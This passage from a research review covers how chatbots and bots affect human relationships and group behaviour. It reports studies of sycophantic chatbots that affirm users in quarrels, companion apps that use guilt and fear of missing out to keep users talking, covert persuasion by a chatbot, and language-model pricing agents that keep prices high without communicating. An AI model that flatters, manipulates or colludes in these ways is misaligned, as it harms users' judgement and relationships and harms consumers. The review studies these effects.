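| Imagined quarrel, 804 people | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, 801 people | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own quarrel, 800 people | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the quarrel. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

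These experiments compared agreement with disapproval and had no neutral group, because participants often took neutral replies as agreement. The results could therefore mean that agreement makes people stubborn, that disapproval makes them sorry, or both.

Anger was not among the main outcomes, but a later experiment measured blame, which is close to it. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 1,099 people use either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot to consider conflicts. After one conversation, those who used the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more and were no worse at seeing that person's point of view. Sycophancy seems to make people surer of themselves without making them angrier at anyone else. That could still prolong a quarrel, since someone who thinks they did nothing wrong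 has no reason to apologise.

Participants in Cheng's experiments rated the sycophantic replies as better and were more willing to use the same chatbot again. A company that trains a model on such ratings will reward flattery, much as a feed trained on engagement can reward insults.

### Would a warning help?

Lawmakers have considered requiring chatbots to carry warnings. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a sycophantic chatbot about a real quarrel. One group saw no label above the chat, and a second saw a banner stating only that the chatbot was an AI. A third group saw a warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. A fourth saw the same warning, which added that this could harm their relationships and well-being.

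The plain AI label had no detectable effect on any measure. Both stronger warnings made people trust the chatbot less and see it as less objective, but neither reliably changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. The results don't rule out a small benefit, since the stronger warnings could have reduced people's certainty that they were right by up to a fifth of a standard deviation.

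The warnings also didn't make people feel any less understood or cared for. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may work through this feeling. They also suggest that people may accept that a chatbot flatters its users but assume that it flatters other people, not them. Both explanations seem plausible, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

### Three weeks of agreement

Most of this evidence comes from single conversations, and friends and relatives might correct the impression that one flattering conversation leaves. In a three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or none. Those with a chatbot discussed a personal topic with it every other day.

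People with the sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent as much time with other people. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask close friends and family.

The researchers attribute the drop in satisfaction to the chatbot raising the standard for feeling understood. On average, the neutral group felt 0.56 points less understood by their chatbot than by other people. In the sycophantic group, this gap was only 0.13 points, and it statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop. In a separate experiment, people who had just talked to a sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make a friend or relative understand them.

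The drop is small, less than a fifth of a point, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure. The study also compared two kinds of chatbot, so it shows the effect of sycophancy rather than of using a chatbot.

In this study, the researchers cleared the chatbots' history after each conversation, yet people felt better understood as the weeks went by. Evidently a person can feel known by a machine that remembers nothing about them, though memory may well strengthen the sense of a relationship, as Kirk and colleagues expected. To find out what memory adds, researchers would have to give the same chatbot to two groups and switch its memory on for only one.

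People may choose a sycophantic chatbot even when they have alternatives. Another 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot without labels, and 54.6% picked the sycophantic one to continue with. They tended to say that it was easy to talk to and that they felt understood, while those who picked the challenging chatbot more often mentioned objective advice.

### Do chatbots make people lonelier?

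People who use chatbots heavily often report worse social lives, but lonely people may also turn to chatbots more. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) randomly assigned nearly 1,000 people to use ChatGPT by text or voice, and on different kinds of topic, for four weeks. But participants chose how long to chat beyond a daily minimum.

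In a randomised trial of ChatGPT, heavier users were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and socialised less with real people. This is only a correlation, because the researchers randomised the kind of chatbot and not the amount of use. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* that the trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made anyone lonelier than they would have been without it.

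In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang and colleagues (2025) analysed more than three million conversations and found signs of emotional involvement concentrated among a small number of users. Averages across all users could therefore conceal serious dependence in a few, but usage records can't show whether those few were in difficulty before they started using ChatGPT.

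Randomized trials of chatbots have found benefits. Gu and colleagues describe one in which people who used Woebot, a chatbot based on cognitive behavioural therapy, had a larger reduction in symptoms of depression after two weeks than people who only received information. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. These trials were too short to show whether using a chatbot helps or harms people in the long term.

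### Guilt at the goodbye

The makers of companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, have a particular reason to prolong conversations. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues analysed chatbots' replies to 1,200 farewells on popular companion apps and found that well over a third used an emotional tactic to keep the user talking. Some appealed to guilt, for instance by asking why the user was leaving so soon. Others used the fear of missing out, by mentioning a selfie that the user hadn't seen yet.

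The researchers then tested the same tactics in experiments with 3,300 American adults. The tactics increased people's activity after they said goodbye by up to 14 times. The effect is less dramatic than it sounds, because someone who gets a polite farewell has little reason to write more.

Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained why people stayed. The angry users resented the message and wrote back to object. If an app records only the length of a chat, these users look the same as contented ones, just as objections look the same as thanks in a feed that counts replies. But the tactics also made people more inclined to stop using the app, so a company that measured success over months might drop the tactics out of self-interest. One app in the analysis, designed for well-being, used none of them.

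### Turkle and "Artificial Intimacy"

Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, has studied people's relationships with computers since the late 1970s. She told Kane, DelViscio and colleagues for *Are AI chatbots making us less human?* that she began with early personal computers. She called the computer a "second self" because it seemed like a mind but not quite one, and working with it changed how people saw themselves. Later she studied talking toys, online games and social media.

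The toys included the Tamagotchi, a digital pet on a keyring that needed regular feeding, and the robot dog AIBO. Turkle saw how readily people cared for them and concluded that we love the things we nurture. She thinks caring for them prepared us for chatbots, which she discusses in *Artificial Intimacy* (2026). In *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What's the harm?* (Perfas, 2026), she says that "using the first person is the original sin of chatbots", because it suggests that there is somebody there. When a wonderful conversation ends, the program doesn't care whether the user goes off to cook pasta or to commit suicide.

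Turkle also argues that governments have cut funding for therapy and social work, and that technology companies then present chatbots as the answer to the shortage. She thinks this lets everyone avoid asking why so many people have no one else to talk to.

Turkle's point that nobody is there doesn't in itself show that anyone is harmed. A diary doesn't care about its owner either, though diaries aren't designed to sound caring. Her claim that artificial intimacy damages human relationships is easier to test. The three-week study partly supports it, since people became less satisfied with their social lives but did not withdraw from them. The evidence gives less support to her emphasis on the first person. Cheng and colleagues found that whether replies were warm and human-sounding or machine-like made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.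 However, that experiment concerned advice, and Turkle is mainly worried about love and friendship.

Some users report that chatbots help them get along with other people. About half of those interviewed for *From Content to Strategy* (2026) said that advice from AI had little or no effect on their relationships, and the rest said that it helped. One man said it was the reason he had a girlfriend. A woman who saw little change still thought that it made her less harsh. Those who found the advice helpful tended to use it less over time because they had learned to manage without it. But these findings rest on a few people's own accounts.

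Kirk and colleagues cite research in which users of companion apps said the apps relieved their loneliness and even helped prevent suicide. They also cite reports of users becoming dependent in ways that resemble unhealthy human relationships. Both may be accurate, because a companion that helps one person through a bad month could occupy another for years. For someone who would otherwise talk to nobody, a chatbot should be compared with having no one to talk to rather than with a good friend. Turkle would presumably answer that we should ask why that person has nobody.

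### How persuasive are chatbots?

A sycophantic chatbot strengthens opinions its user already has, but chatbots can also change people's minds. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert persuasion by a chatbot on 3,160 people. Whenever a particular economic policy came up in conversation, the chatbot argued against the user's view of it. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

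This is reassuring about one kind of covert influence, but it doesn't show that secrecy weakens arguments. An open conversation about a policy can consist entirely of argument, whereas a covert campaign has to wait for the subject to come up. A chatbot that raised the subject itself might have more effect but also be easier to detect. Even a one-point effect could matter in a close election if millions of people used the same chatbot.

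The difference between one point and 21 suggests that people need to hear an argument at some length. An earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), provides more direct evidence on whether emotion or information persuades people. In experiments with nearly 77,000 people, models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to supply plenty of facts and evidence. Telling stories and appealing to the listener's moral values worked less well. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so some of the "information" they supplied was false.

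Facts may matter less in other decisions. Someone deciding whether to give to a charity may respond more to one child's story than to statistics, and we can't assume the finding about political opinions explains donations.

A chatbot asked about a personal quarrel has almost no facts except those the user provides. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Such omissions can help make a user more certain. The warm tone made no difference in that experiment, but feeling understood helped to explain why, over three weeks, people increasingly preferred the chatbot's advice. Emotion may therefore have more effect on whether people return than on whether they change their minds in any one conversation.

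### Can chatbots calm a quarrel?

A reply that considers both people in a quarrel might help end it. In *Leveraging AI for Democratic Discourse*, Argyle and colleagues (2023) arranged online chats between people who disagreed about gun control. For some pairs, a language model suggested more considerate ways to phrase messages before they were sent, and people could ignore the suggestions. The suggestions improved how people rated the conversations without changing their opinions about guns.

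*Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots* (2026) describes a field experiment on Reddit. When a user posted an insult, a bot sometimes replied with one of 35 messages meant to calm the argument, for example by apologising on behalf of one of the people arguing. The paper reports fewer insults as a result. The researchers wrote all the replies, so the experiment isn't evidence about what language models can do. But it suggests that the replies needn't be tailored to the quarrel, and that a third party can help even if it is a program.

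Conversation with a civil chatbot may also improve people's view of their opponents. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), people discussed politics with a chatbot instructed to use respectful language. Before the experiment, the researchers tested it with both polite and toxic messages, and its replies stayed civil, which people seldom manage when insulted. Patience is easier for the chatbot because it has nothing to lose in the argument, but that may also make its patience less impressive.

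All three studies deal with arguments between strangers or about politics. People with a long-running family quarrel have more to forgive, and a calmer tone might not help if one of them is owed an apology. A model that smoothed over every dispute would also make it harder to express justified anger.

### Do habits carry over to other people?

Gambino and colleagues raised the possibility that people would treat one another according to scripts they had learned with machines. Gu and colleagues call this "norm leakage". They start from the blunt style many people use with chatbots, which works because a chatbot answers a curt command as readily as a polite request. People who practise this style every day may use it with colleagues too. Sycophancy would add to the problem, because users would get used to a capable partner that never objects and might then find it irritating when a person does.

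Gu and colleagues support the proposal with experiments by Tey and colleagues, Harrell and Traeger, Zhang and colleagues, and Kim and McGill. In each experiment, contact with a machine affected how people later judged or treated other people.

| Researchers | Contact with the machine | Effect on later behaviour or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Tey and colleagues | People talked to GPT-4, which the researchers presented as an AI or as a person called Alex | Those who thought it was an AI judged an unrelated person's work more harshly |
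| Harrell and Traeger | People played economic games with bots that defected | They cooperated less with other people |
| Zhang and colleagues | An AI treated people unfairly | They were less willing to punish people who had wronged somebody else |
| Kim and McGill | People saw machines with human-like social and emotional abilities | They became more tolerant of the mistreatment of workers |

Tey's experiment is the closest to the proposal. Both groups used the same model, so only their belief about it differed. Those who thought they were talking to an AI became more demanding in their writing, and their later judgements were slightly harsher, by 0.24 standard deviations. We can't tell from this comparison alone whether talking to an AI made people harsher or talking to "Alex" made them kinder. A group that talked to nobody would help to settle that.

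The other experiments appear to involve different processes. Harrell and Traeger's participants may have become wary after being cheated, which would be reasonable with any partner. Kim and McGill suggest that when machines show emotions and social skills, people start to see humans and machines as alike, and so see other people as less human. LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* describes one of their studies, in which people who had watched robots dance were more likely to support replacing workers' meals with shakes. But when robots had extreme abilities unlike any human's, the effect reversed and people saw other people as more human.

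Zhang's result matters particularly for anger. People often enforce rules by punishing those who break them, even when they aren't the victims. If unfair treatment by software makes people less willing to punish rule-breakers, the software could weaken a rule that doesn't involve it.

*Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) reports two randomised experiments in which exposure to an AI changed the language that human teammates shared, what they paid attention to and how cohesive they were, regardless of the AI's quality. These are third-order differences because they concern how people deal with one another.

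These experiments show that a brief encounter with a machine can affect how people behave toward others soon afterward, but they don't establish a lasting change in manners. Gu and colleagues acknowledge this, and Yasseri and colleagues also separate the established effects from the proposed long-term ones. The idea that years of giving orders to chatbots will make people ruder, and that sycophancy will speed this up, is still conjecture.

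There are reasons to doubt that habits formed with chatbots carry over to conversations with people. People talk to dogs and toddlers in ways they would never talk to their boss, and they rarely mix these up. Text messages had already made much writing curt before chatbots became common. Some people may even practise patience with a chatbot. Gu and colleagues reply that habits spread more easily between similar situations, and that talking to a chatbot increasingly resembles talking to a person. Their argument is a good reason to look for the effect, but it is not evidence that the effect exists. They recommend following people over time and comparing their use of AI with how they speak to others.

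They also suggest designing models that don't flatter and that respond calmly but firmly to demeaning messages. Researchers could test this now by giving some people a deferential model and others a firmer one for several months. However, users annoyed by the firmer model might switch to another.

### Are people becoming more robotic?

In August 2026 newspapers and websites reported a stronger claim. Tangermann's article for Futurism was headlined *Alarming Study Suggests That Using AI Is Turning Humans More Robotic* (2026). The study, by Ozturkcan and colleagues in the journal *AI & Society*, is about robots and chatbots in customer service. The researchers propose that customers who deal with them repeatedly will drop their quirks and start to communicate in ways that machines can process easily. They call the result "robotoid humanness".

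The study is theoretical and the researchers did not test anyone, as ScienceAlert points out and Tangermann's article mentions further down. Confusion about this is understandable, because the University of Birmingham's *Interacting with customer service AI can make people act more like robots* said the research "has found" an effect on how consumers see themselves.

The claim that people simplify their speech for machines is well supported. Rudaz and colleagues describe people doing this with the robot Pepper, and callers do it when they say "billing" loudly and slowly to an automated phone line. The claim that people keep talking this way afterwards, or come to think of themselves differently, is untested. A researcher could record customers talking to a friend before and after several weeks of dealing with a company's chatbot, and compare them with customers who had dealt with human staff.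 If the theory is right, the chatbot users' conversation should become noticeably plainer and more predictable.

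## What happens when many people and many machines act together?

Researchers can measure how a chatbot affects one person's manners, but they can't predict a crowd's behavior by adding up such measurements. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) shows why with an imaginary riot in which each person has a "threshold", the number of others who must join in before that person does.

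Suppose 100 people are standing in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the window still breaks, but nobody else joins. Granovetter imagined newspapers describing the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker among them, although the crowds differ by only one person.

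Let r be the share of the crowd that has joined so far, and F(r) the share whose thresholds are r or lower. At the next step, a share F(r) of the crowd will have joined, and the process stops when F(r) equals r. The calculation doesn't use the average threshold, which is why two crowds with almost the same average can behave so differently.

A machine can fill the gap. Suppose the crowd is online and the riot is a pile-on of angry comments. If one automated account always posts an angry comment, it and the first angry person make two, so both people with a threshold of 2 join and the pile-on spreads to everybody. This assumes that people count the bot. They may do so even if they know it is a bot, because *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* reports that people kept following the herd when they played a game with bots.

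Real people don't follow their thresholds as exactly as the people in Granovetter's model. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) simulated crowds whose members sometimes act too early or hold back too long. A little randomness made the outcome easier to predict, not harder, because one missing person no longer stopped everyone else from joining.

### Petrol prices and a stock-market crash

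Sellers compete by watching one another's prices, and many now use software to do this. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing algorithms became widely available in 2017. The researchers had no list of the stations that used one, so they looked for stations whose pricing changed abruptly. Most of these changes came at around the time the software spread. Because stations that adopt new software may also be run better or worse than others, the researchers used decisions by each brand's headquarters to predict which stations would adopt it.

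In an earlier working paper on the same market, Assad reported that adopting the software raised profit margins by 9%, but only where a station had competitors. In places with exactly two stations, margins did not change if one of them adopted it and rose by 28% if both did. This pattern suggests that the programs weakened competition, because if they had merely made each station better at setting prices, a station without competitors should have gained too. One possible reason competition weakened is that a price cut attracts few extra customers if the station across the road matches it within minutes. There was no direct evidence that any company had broken the rules.

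Programs can learn to keep prices high without communicating. Tsvetkova and colleagues review simulations in which programs learned to do this by trial and error, and experiments in which such programs often colluded more than people did in small markets. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports that pricing agents built on language models quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Harmless-looking phrases in the agents' instructions substantially affected how high prices went, partly because of concern about starting a price war. This makes regulation difficult, because a shop owner could write such a phrase without intending to fix prices.

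Algorithms can also make prices collapse. During the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, an automated program rapidly sold a large number of futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues compared transactions in those contracts that day with those on the previous three days, and found that high-frequency traders, who use very fast automated programs, did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. In an earlier draft, they concluded that these traders had not triggered the crash, but that their responses to the heavy selling had made prices swing more. Both findings can be true if trading that is harmless on an ordinary day does damage when somebody is selling heavily.

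The trading algorithms did not change what they were doing during the crash, whereas frightened traders would have, so the crash only resembled a panic. According to Tsvetkova and colleagues, trading algorithms tend to react in similar ways to the same public information, so their trades are more alike than those of human traders. One proposed remedy is to process trades in batches at slower intervals, which would reduce the advantage of speed.

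### Three bots and a colouring puzzle

Machines can also help a group that has got stuck. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, recruited 4,000 people to play a colouring game in 230 networks. Each network had 20 positions, and each player controlled one, which they could make green, orange or purple. Players could see only the colours of the positions directly connected to theirs. The group had five minutes to colour the network so that no two connected positions matched, and everyone earned more the faster it finished.

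The obvious strategy is to pick the colour that clashes with the fewest neighbours. If everybody does this, the group can get stuck with one clash left that no single player can fix by changing colour. To get past this point, somebody has to choose a colour that temporarily creates more clashes.

In most of the games, the researchers replaced three of the people with bots. The bots followed the obvious strategy, but some also chose a colour at random 10% or 30% of the time. People playing without bots solved 20 of their 30 games, with a median time of 232 seconds. When the bots held the three best-connected positions and chose at random 10% of the time, groups solved 17 of 20 games, with a median time of 103 seconds.

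Bots with no randomness reduced clashes, but they made the people around them experiment less, so groups stayed stuck longer. Bots that were random 30% of the time got groups unstuck but caused too many new clashes. Bots that were random 10% of the time reduced both problems, even between people who had no direct connection to a bot. But people were less satisfied with their neighbours the more randomly the bots behaved, so a designer who relied on users' ratings might have removed the bots that helped most.

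Only one of the nine combinations of randomness and position clearly did better than people alone, and one success in nine could be luck. But when the researchers repeated that combination with another 340 people, who knew they were playing with bots, the groups solved the puzzle about as quickly. The machine penalty may not have mattered here because all the players wanted the same result and had nothing to gain by exploiting a bot. In a later theoretical study, *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents*, Jones, Pauls and Fu (2021) found that the benefit depends on how designers build in the randomness and on the characteristics of the group.

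### Steering assistance and taking turns

In the colouring game, the bots improved how people dealt with one another. *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023) reports the opposite. The experiment paired up 300 people, who each drove a small robotic car over the internet for ten rounds. The two cars started at opposite ends of a single road, and drivers earned up to $1.50 a round for reaching the other end quickly. To avoid a crash, someone had to leave the road, which cut that car's speed by 75%. A fair solution is to take turns giving way.

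Some cars braked automatically when they came close to an obstacle, some swerved automatically, some did both and some did neither. Half of the pairs could also send two messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!". The table shows the share of rounds in which drivers gave way as part of taking turns.

| Assistance | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
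| Steering | 0% | 0% |
| Braking and steering | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Drivers who couldn't send messages rarely took turns even without steering assistance, so the assistance could not reduce turn-taking much. The difference was large among pairs who could communicate. Steering assistance made it safe to go straight at the other car, so drivers sped up, left the swerving to the machine and seldom sent a message. Braking assistance slowed the cars down and left the decision to the drivers.

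To see whether the effect lasted, the researchers had 15 more pairs drive five rounds with steering assistance, then five without. After the assistance ended, the drivers gave way no more often than before. This is evidence that the effect persists, though the test covered only five rounds. These pairs had also had no earlier chance to develop a habit of taking turns, so the result shows only that the habit failed to form. A better test of whether an existing habit recovers would let pairs establish it by driving without assistance, then switch the assistance on and off again.

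Despite the loss of give and take, drivers with steering assistance finished 2.5 seconds sooner on average, earned about 12 cents more per round and crashed less than those without any assistance. Being let through made drivers more satisfied with the other person, but earning more did not. The habit of give and take might matter more on a real street, for instance when an ambulance needs everyone to give way.

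In *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with another 240 people, using either physical or virtual cars. People communicated and returned favours more when the cars were real, but steering assistance outweighed this benefit.

Machines can also strengthen cooperation, depending on their role. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020), 1,024 people played a game in which they could contribute to a common good. When bots intervened in people's choice of partners, cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4%. These bots changed who interacted with whom, unlike the steering assistance, which removed a reason for people to interact.

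### Do bots spread anger?

Social bots are automated accounts that pretend to be people, and they can make a crowd look larger or angrier than it is. Tsvetkova and colleagues cite estimates that 9% to 15% of Twitter's users were bots. They also review a study of the 2017 referendum on Catalan independence, which found that 19% of interactions were bots contacting people and only 3% were people contacting bots. The bots had few connections, but they targeted well-connected people, often on only one side of the dispute, with inflammatory posts.

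These figures describe what people may have seen rather than how they felt. Most interactions (76%) were between people, who can get angry without bots. Researchers also struggle to tell bots from people, because many accounts are partly automated. The review groups negative and inflammatory content together, so it doesn't show whether bots spread fear as well as anger.

Some evidence suggests that people pick up the mood of a bot's posts. On Reddit, people who replied to openly automated joke accounts tended to match the sentiment and wording of the bots' posts. But joining in with a joke is very different from catching someone's rage. In simulations, bots that pushed an opinion gently spread it further than more assertive accounts, because they did not drive away their followers. An owner who wants to change opinions may therefore do better with a calm bot, though one who wants to start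 a quarrel has good reason to make the bot insulting.

Twitter's bots at the time mainly retweeted. A bot that runs on a language model can write its own posts, answer objections and argue for hours. Running such bots in large numbers is also feasible, as the audit of X by Morosini and colleagues showed. The older figures are therefore a poor guide to how much hostility these bots could spread. To measure their effect, researchers would have to compare what people write after encountering the bots with what similar people write when they haven't encountered them.

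### Groups made only of AI agents

Groups that contain no people are easier to study. The experiment in which agents settled on shared names comes from *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). Two agents at a time each picked a letter from a list of ten. They gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered only its last five encounters, and its instructions did not mention a wider group. Populations of 24 agents still settled on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models.

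Groups settled on some letters more often than others, even when the agents had shown no preference at first. With only Q and M to choose from, agents using the model Llama 3.1 began by picking M 50.8% of the time, which is too close to half to count as a preference. By their third encounter, they picked it about 56% of the time, because they reacted differently to similar histories depending on which letter had succeeded or failed. Most groups then settled on M, a result that testing one agent on one choice would not have revealed.

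The researchers also added agents that always used the other letter. With one model, one such agent in a group of 48 was enough to overturn the weaker of the two conventions. With another model, it took 67% of the group to overturn the stronger one. In a similar experiment with people, the tipping point was about 25%.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied opinions instead of letters. A typical run used 50 copies of one model. One copy at a time received a list of all the others' current opinions and chose between two positions, with no memory of earlier choices. The researchers tested nine models on 100 pairs of positions, including gun rights against gun control and tea against coffee.

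One equation described nearly all the results. The probability that an agent chooses position A is ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}, where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to +1. Here m is the balance of opinion, which is −1 if everyone supports B and +1 if everyone supports A, h is the model's own leaning toward A or B, and β is how strongly the model follows the majority.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1, a slight leaning towards A. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses A about 60% of the time, so the group moves towards A. But if 90% of the group already supports B, m is −0.8 and an agent chooses A only about 6% of the time. The group then stays with B, although every member leans towards A. If h were 0.4, an agent would choose A about 17% of the time. That is more than the 10% who already support A, so its support would grow until it had a majority.

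De Marzo and colleagues call a group "misaligned" if it settles on the position opposite to the one it would reach from an even start. A group of agents that would settle on tea from an even start but ends up supporting coffee is misaligned, so the word sounds more alarming than it should. Still, groups could get trapped this way on more than 60% of the pairs of positions with the model Gemma 3 27B, and on about 30% with GPT-5 Mini.

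Outsiders could also trap a group in an opinion. The researchers added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50 that was choosing between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". The group switched sides and did not switch back after the researchers removed the newcomers. On renewable energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. For some other pairs of opinions, fewer than 10% were enough.

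AI agents also interact outside laboratories, for example on the website Moltbook. De Marzo and colleagues cite research that found patterns there that are typical of human social networks. But similar patterns can have different causes, and nobody can restart a live website with evenly split opinion to see whether the outcome would differ.

### Would mixed groups behave the same way?

In De Marzo's experiments, the agents saw everybody's opinion, heard no arguments and had nothing at stake. People usually see only a few others' opinions, remember what they said last week and may have reasons for it. They may also give less weight to an opinion if they know it comes from a machine.

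People can also leave a system they share with machines. Tsvetkova and colleagues describe online auctions in which programs placed bids at the last moment. First-time bidders who lost to these programs became less likely to take part in another auction. Researchers can't observe such departures in an experiment that keeps everyone until the end.

A mixed group of people and machines won't necessarily perform somewhere between an all-human group and an all-machine one. Tsvetkova and colleagues report a cooperative game in which groups of people and bots did worse than groups of either alone. The designers had trained the bots on human behaviour, but the bots adapted more slowly than people did.

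De Marzo's result could still matter for people in one respect. Each agent responded to the opinions it saw, not to how many agents held them. People also judge what others think from what they see, so a few accounts that post constantly could look like a majority. A handful of people who never give in could also sway a large group of agents. Ashery and colleagues recommend testing groups that mix people and agents, first in the laboratory and then on social media.

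### Many copies of one model

In Granovetter's example, a riot grew one person at a time because each person had a different threshold, the number of others who had to join before that person would. Copies of one program may all have the same threshold. If 100 copies are each set to sell shares once 30 other traders have sold, none of them will sell after the 29th sale, but all 100 will after the 30th.

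Copies of a model can also make the same mistakes. Suppose two doctors each miss 10% of tumours. If their mistakes are unrelated, they both miss only 1% of tumours. But if both rely entirely on one model that misses 10%, they miss the same 10%, and the second opinion adds nothing. Yasseri and colleagues list such correlated errors among the risks of combining people and machines.

Choices can become uniform in the same way. When Ashery and colleagues offered agents the whole alphabet, the agents overwhelmingly picked A. With the list of ten letters, different models tended to pick different letters, so a population that mixed several models might be less uniform. The researchers suggest testing this.

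It is harder to say whether people's language and ideas are narrowing. In the team experiments by Riedl and colleagues, exposure to an AI changed the language that teammates shared, but people can adopt a machine's vocabulary and still disagree. Tsvetkova and colleagues describe an analysis of 71 years of professional Go games, which found that the program AlphaGo led players to new strategies and better decisions. This seems to have broadened players' thinking, but they could all have improved by learning the same new moves. To detect narrowing, researchers would have to measure how much work varies between people, with and without the same model, as well as how good each piece is.

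People can use the same model and still form different opinions. If two quarrelling sisters both consult a sycophantic chatbot, the same kind of advice may make each surer that she is right and push them further apart.

Tsvetkova and colleagues want policymakers to protect the variety of machines in a system, and Wikipedia shows why. Its editors rely on many simple bots with different jobs, including ClueBot NG, which removes vandalism. When ClueBot NG went out of service, human editors and other programs still cleaned up the vandalism, though more slowly.

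## When do people defer to a machine, and who is blamed when it fails?

Any Wikipedia editor can undo a bot's edit, but an employee may have less freedom to reject the output of a program their employer has installed. Obedience alone doesn't show whether someone believes the machine's output. Yasseri and colleagues therefore separate four things that people often confuse. Trust is what a person expects of a machine, for instance that it is competent and reliable. Reliance means acting on the machine's output. Authority comes from an organisation's rule that the output counts, and legitimacy depends on whether people accept that rule.

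They illustrate the difference with an imaginary workplace where an AI recommends who should do which job. Suppose it is a home-care agency, and the program suggests which carer visits which client. At first the carers can question a suggestion, and a manager decides. Then the agency turns the suggestions into default assignments, and a carer who wants to change one has to justify the change in writing. The program now has much more authority, though it is no better than before.

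A carer who thinks the program underestimates travel times would have complained under the first arrangement, but under the second she makes the visit because she has five minutes between clients and no time to write a justification. She relies on the program more without trusting it more. A colleague might trust the program's timetables completely but object on grounds of legitimacy to a computer deciding who helps an old man wash. If the agency measured only how many suggestions its staff accepted, both carers would look like satisfied users.

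Even when no rule forces people to comply, they can also trust a machine less and still be influenced by it. For example, warning labels on a sycophantic chatbot made people trust it less but did not reliably reduce its influence.

### Too much reliance and too little

Researchers call too much confidence in automated recommendations "automation bias" and the opposite mistake "algorithm aversion". Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people avoided algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. People were less forgiving of these mistakes than of human ones, according to MIT's *How we really judge AI*. But Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's, a preference they called "algorithm appreciation".

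Both findings could be true of the same person, who might prefer the algorithm at first but give up on it after its first mistake. The task also matters. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no — even when AI is right* (2025) describes an analysis by Xin Qin and colleagues of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. People tended to prefer AI if they thought it was more capable than a person and that the decision didn't need to take account of them as individuals. If either condition was missing, they preferred a human. They might accept an AI's stock forecast, for example, but want a doctor to check them for skin cancer even if the AI was more accurate. Seeing an algorithm fail makes it look less capable, which helps to explain algorithm aversion.

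People's opinions of AI were also more favourable than their behaviour towards it. The American Marketing Association's *When consumers prefer human advice over AI and what policymakers should know* reports a similar result from another meta-analysis. People who only judged advice thought AI's was as good as a human's, but people who had to decide whether to follow it generally preferred the human's. Surveys of what people think of AI advice may therefore overestimate how much they would rely on it.

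Experts may also be selective about when they defer to AI. In *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion*, experts who assessed investments believed that AI could use explicit knowledge but were less confident that it could use tacit knowledge, which people find hard to put into words. Whether they accepted its advice depended on what the advice was.

There is less evidence about how people rely on current language models. Yasseri and colleagues cite a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and others in which workers with AI did better than unaided workers on tasks within the system's abilities, and worse on tasks beyond them. Users can't easily tell which tasks are which, and the answer changes with each new model. A worker who learned last year where a model fails may now distrust newer models on tasks they can do.

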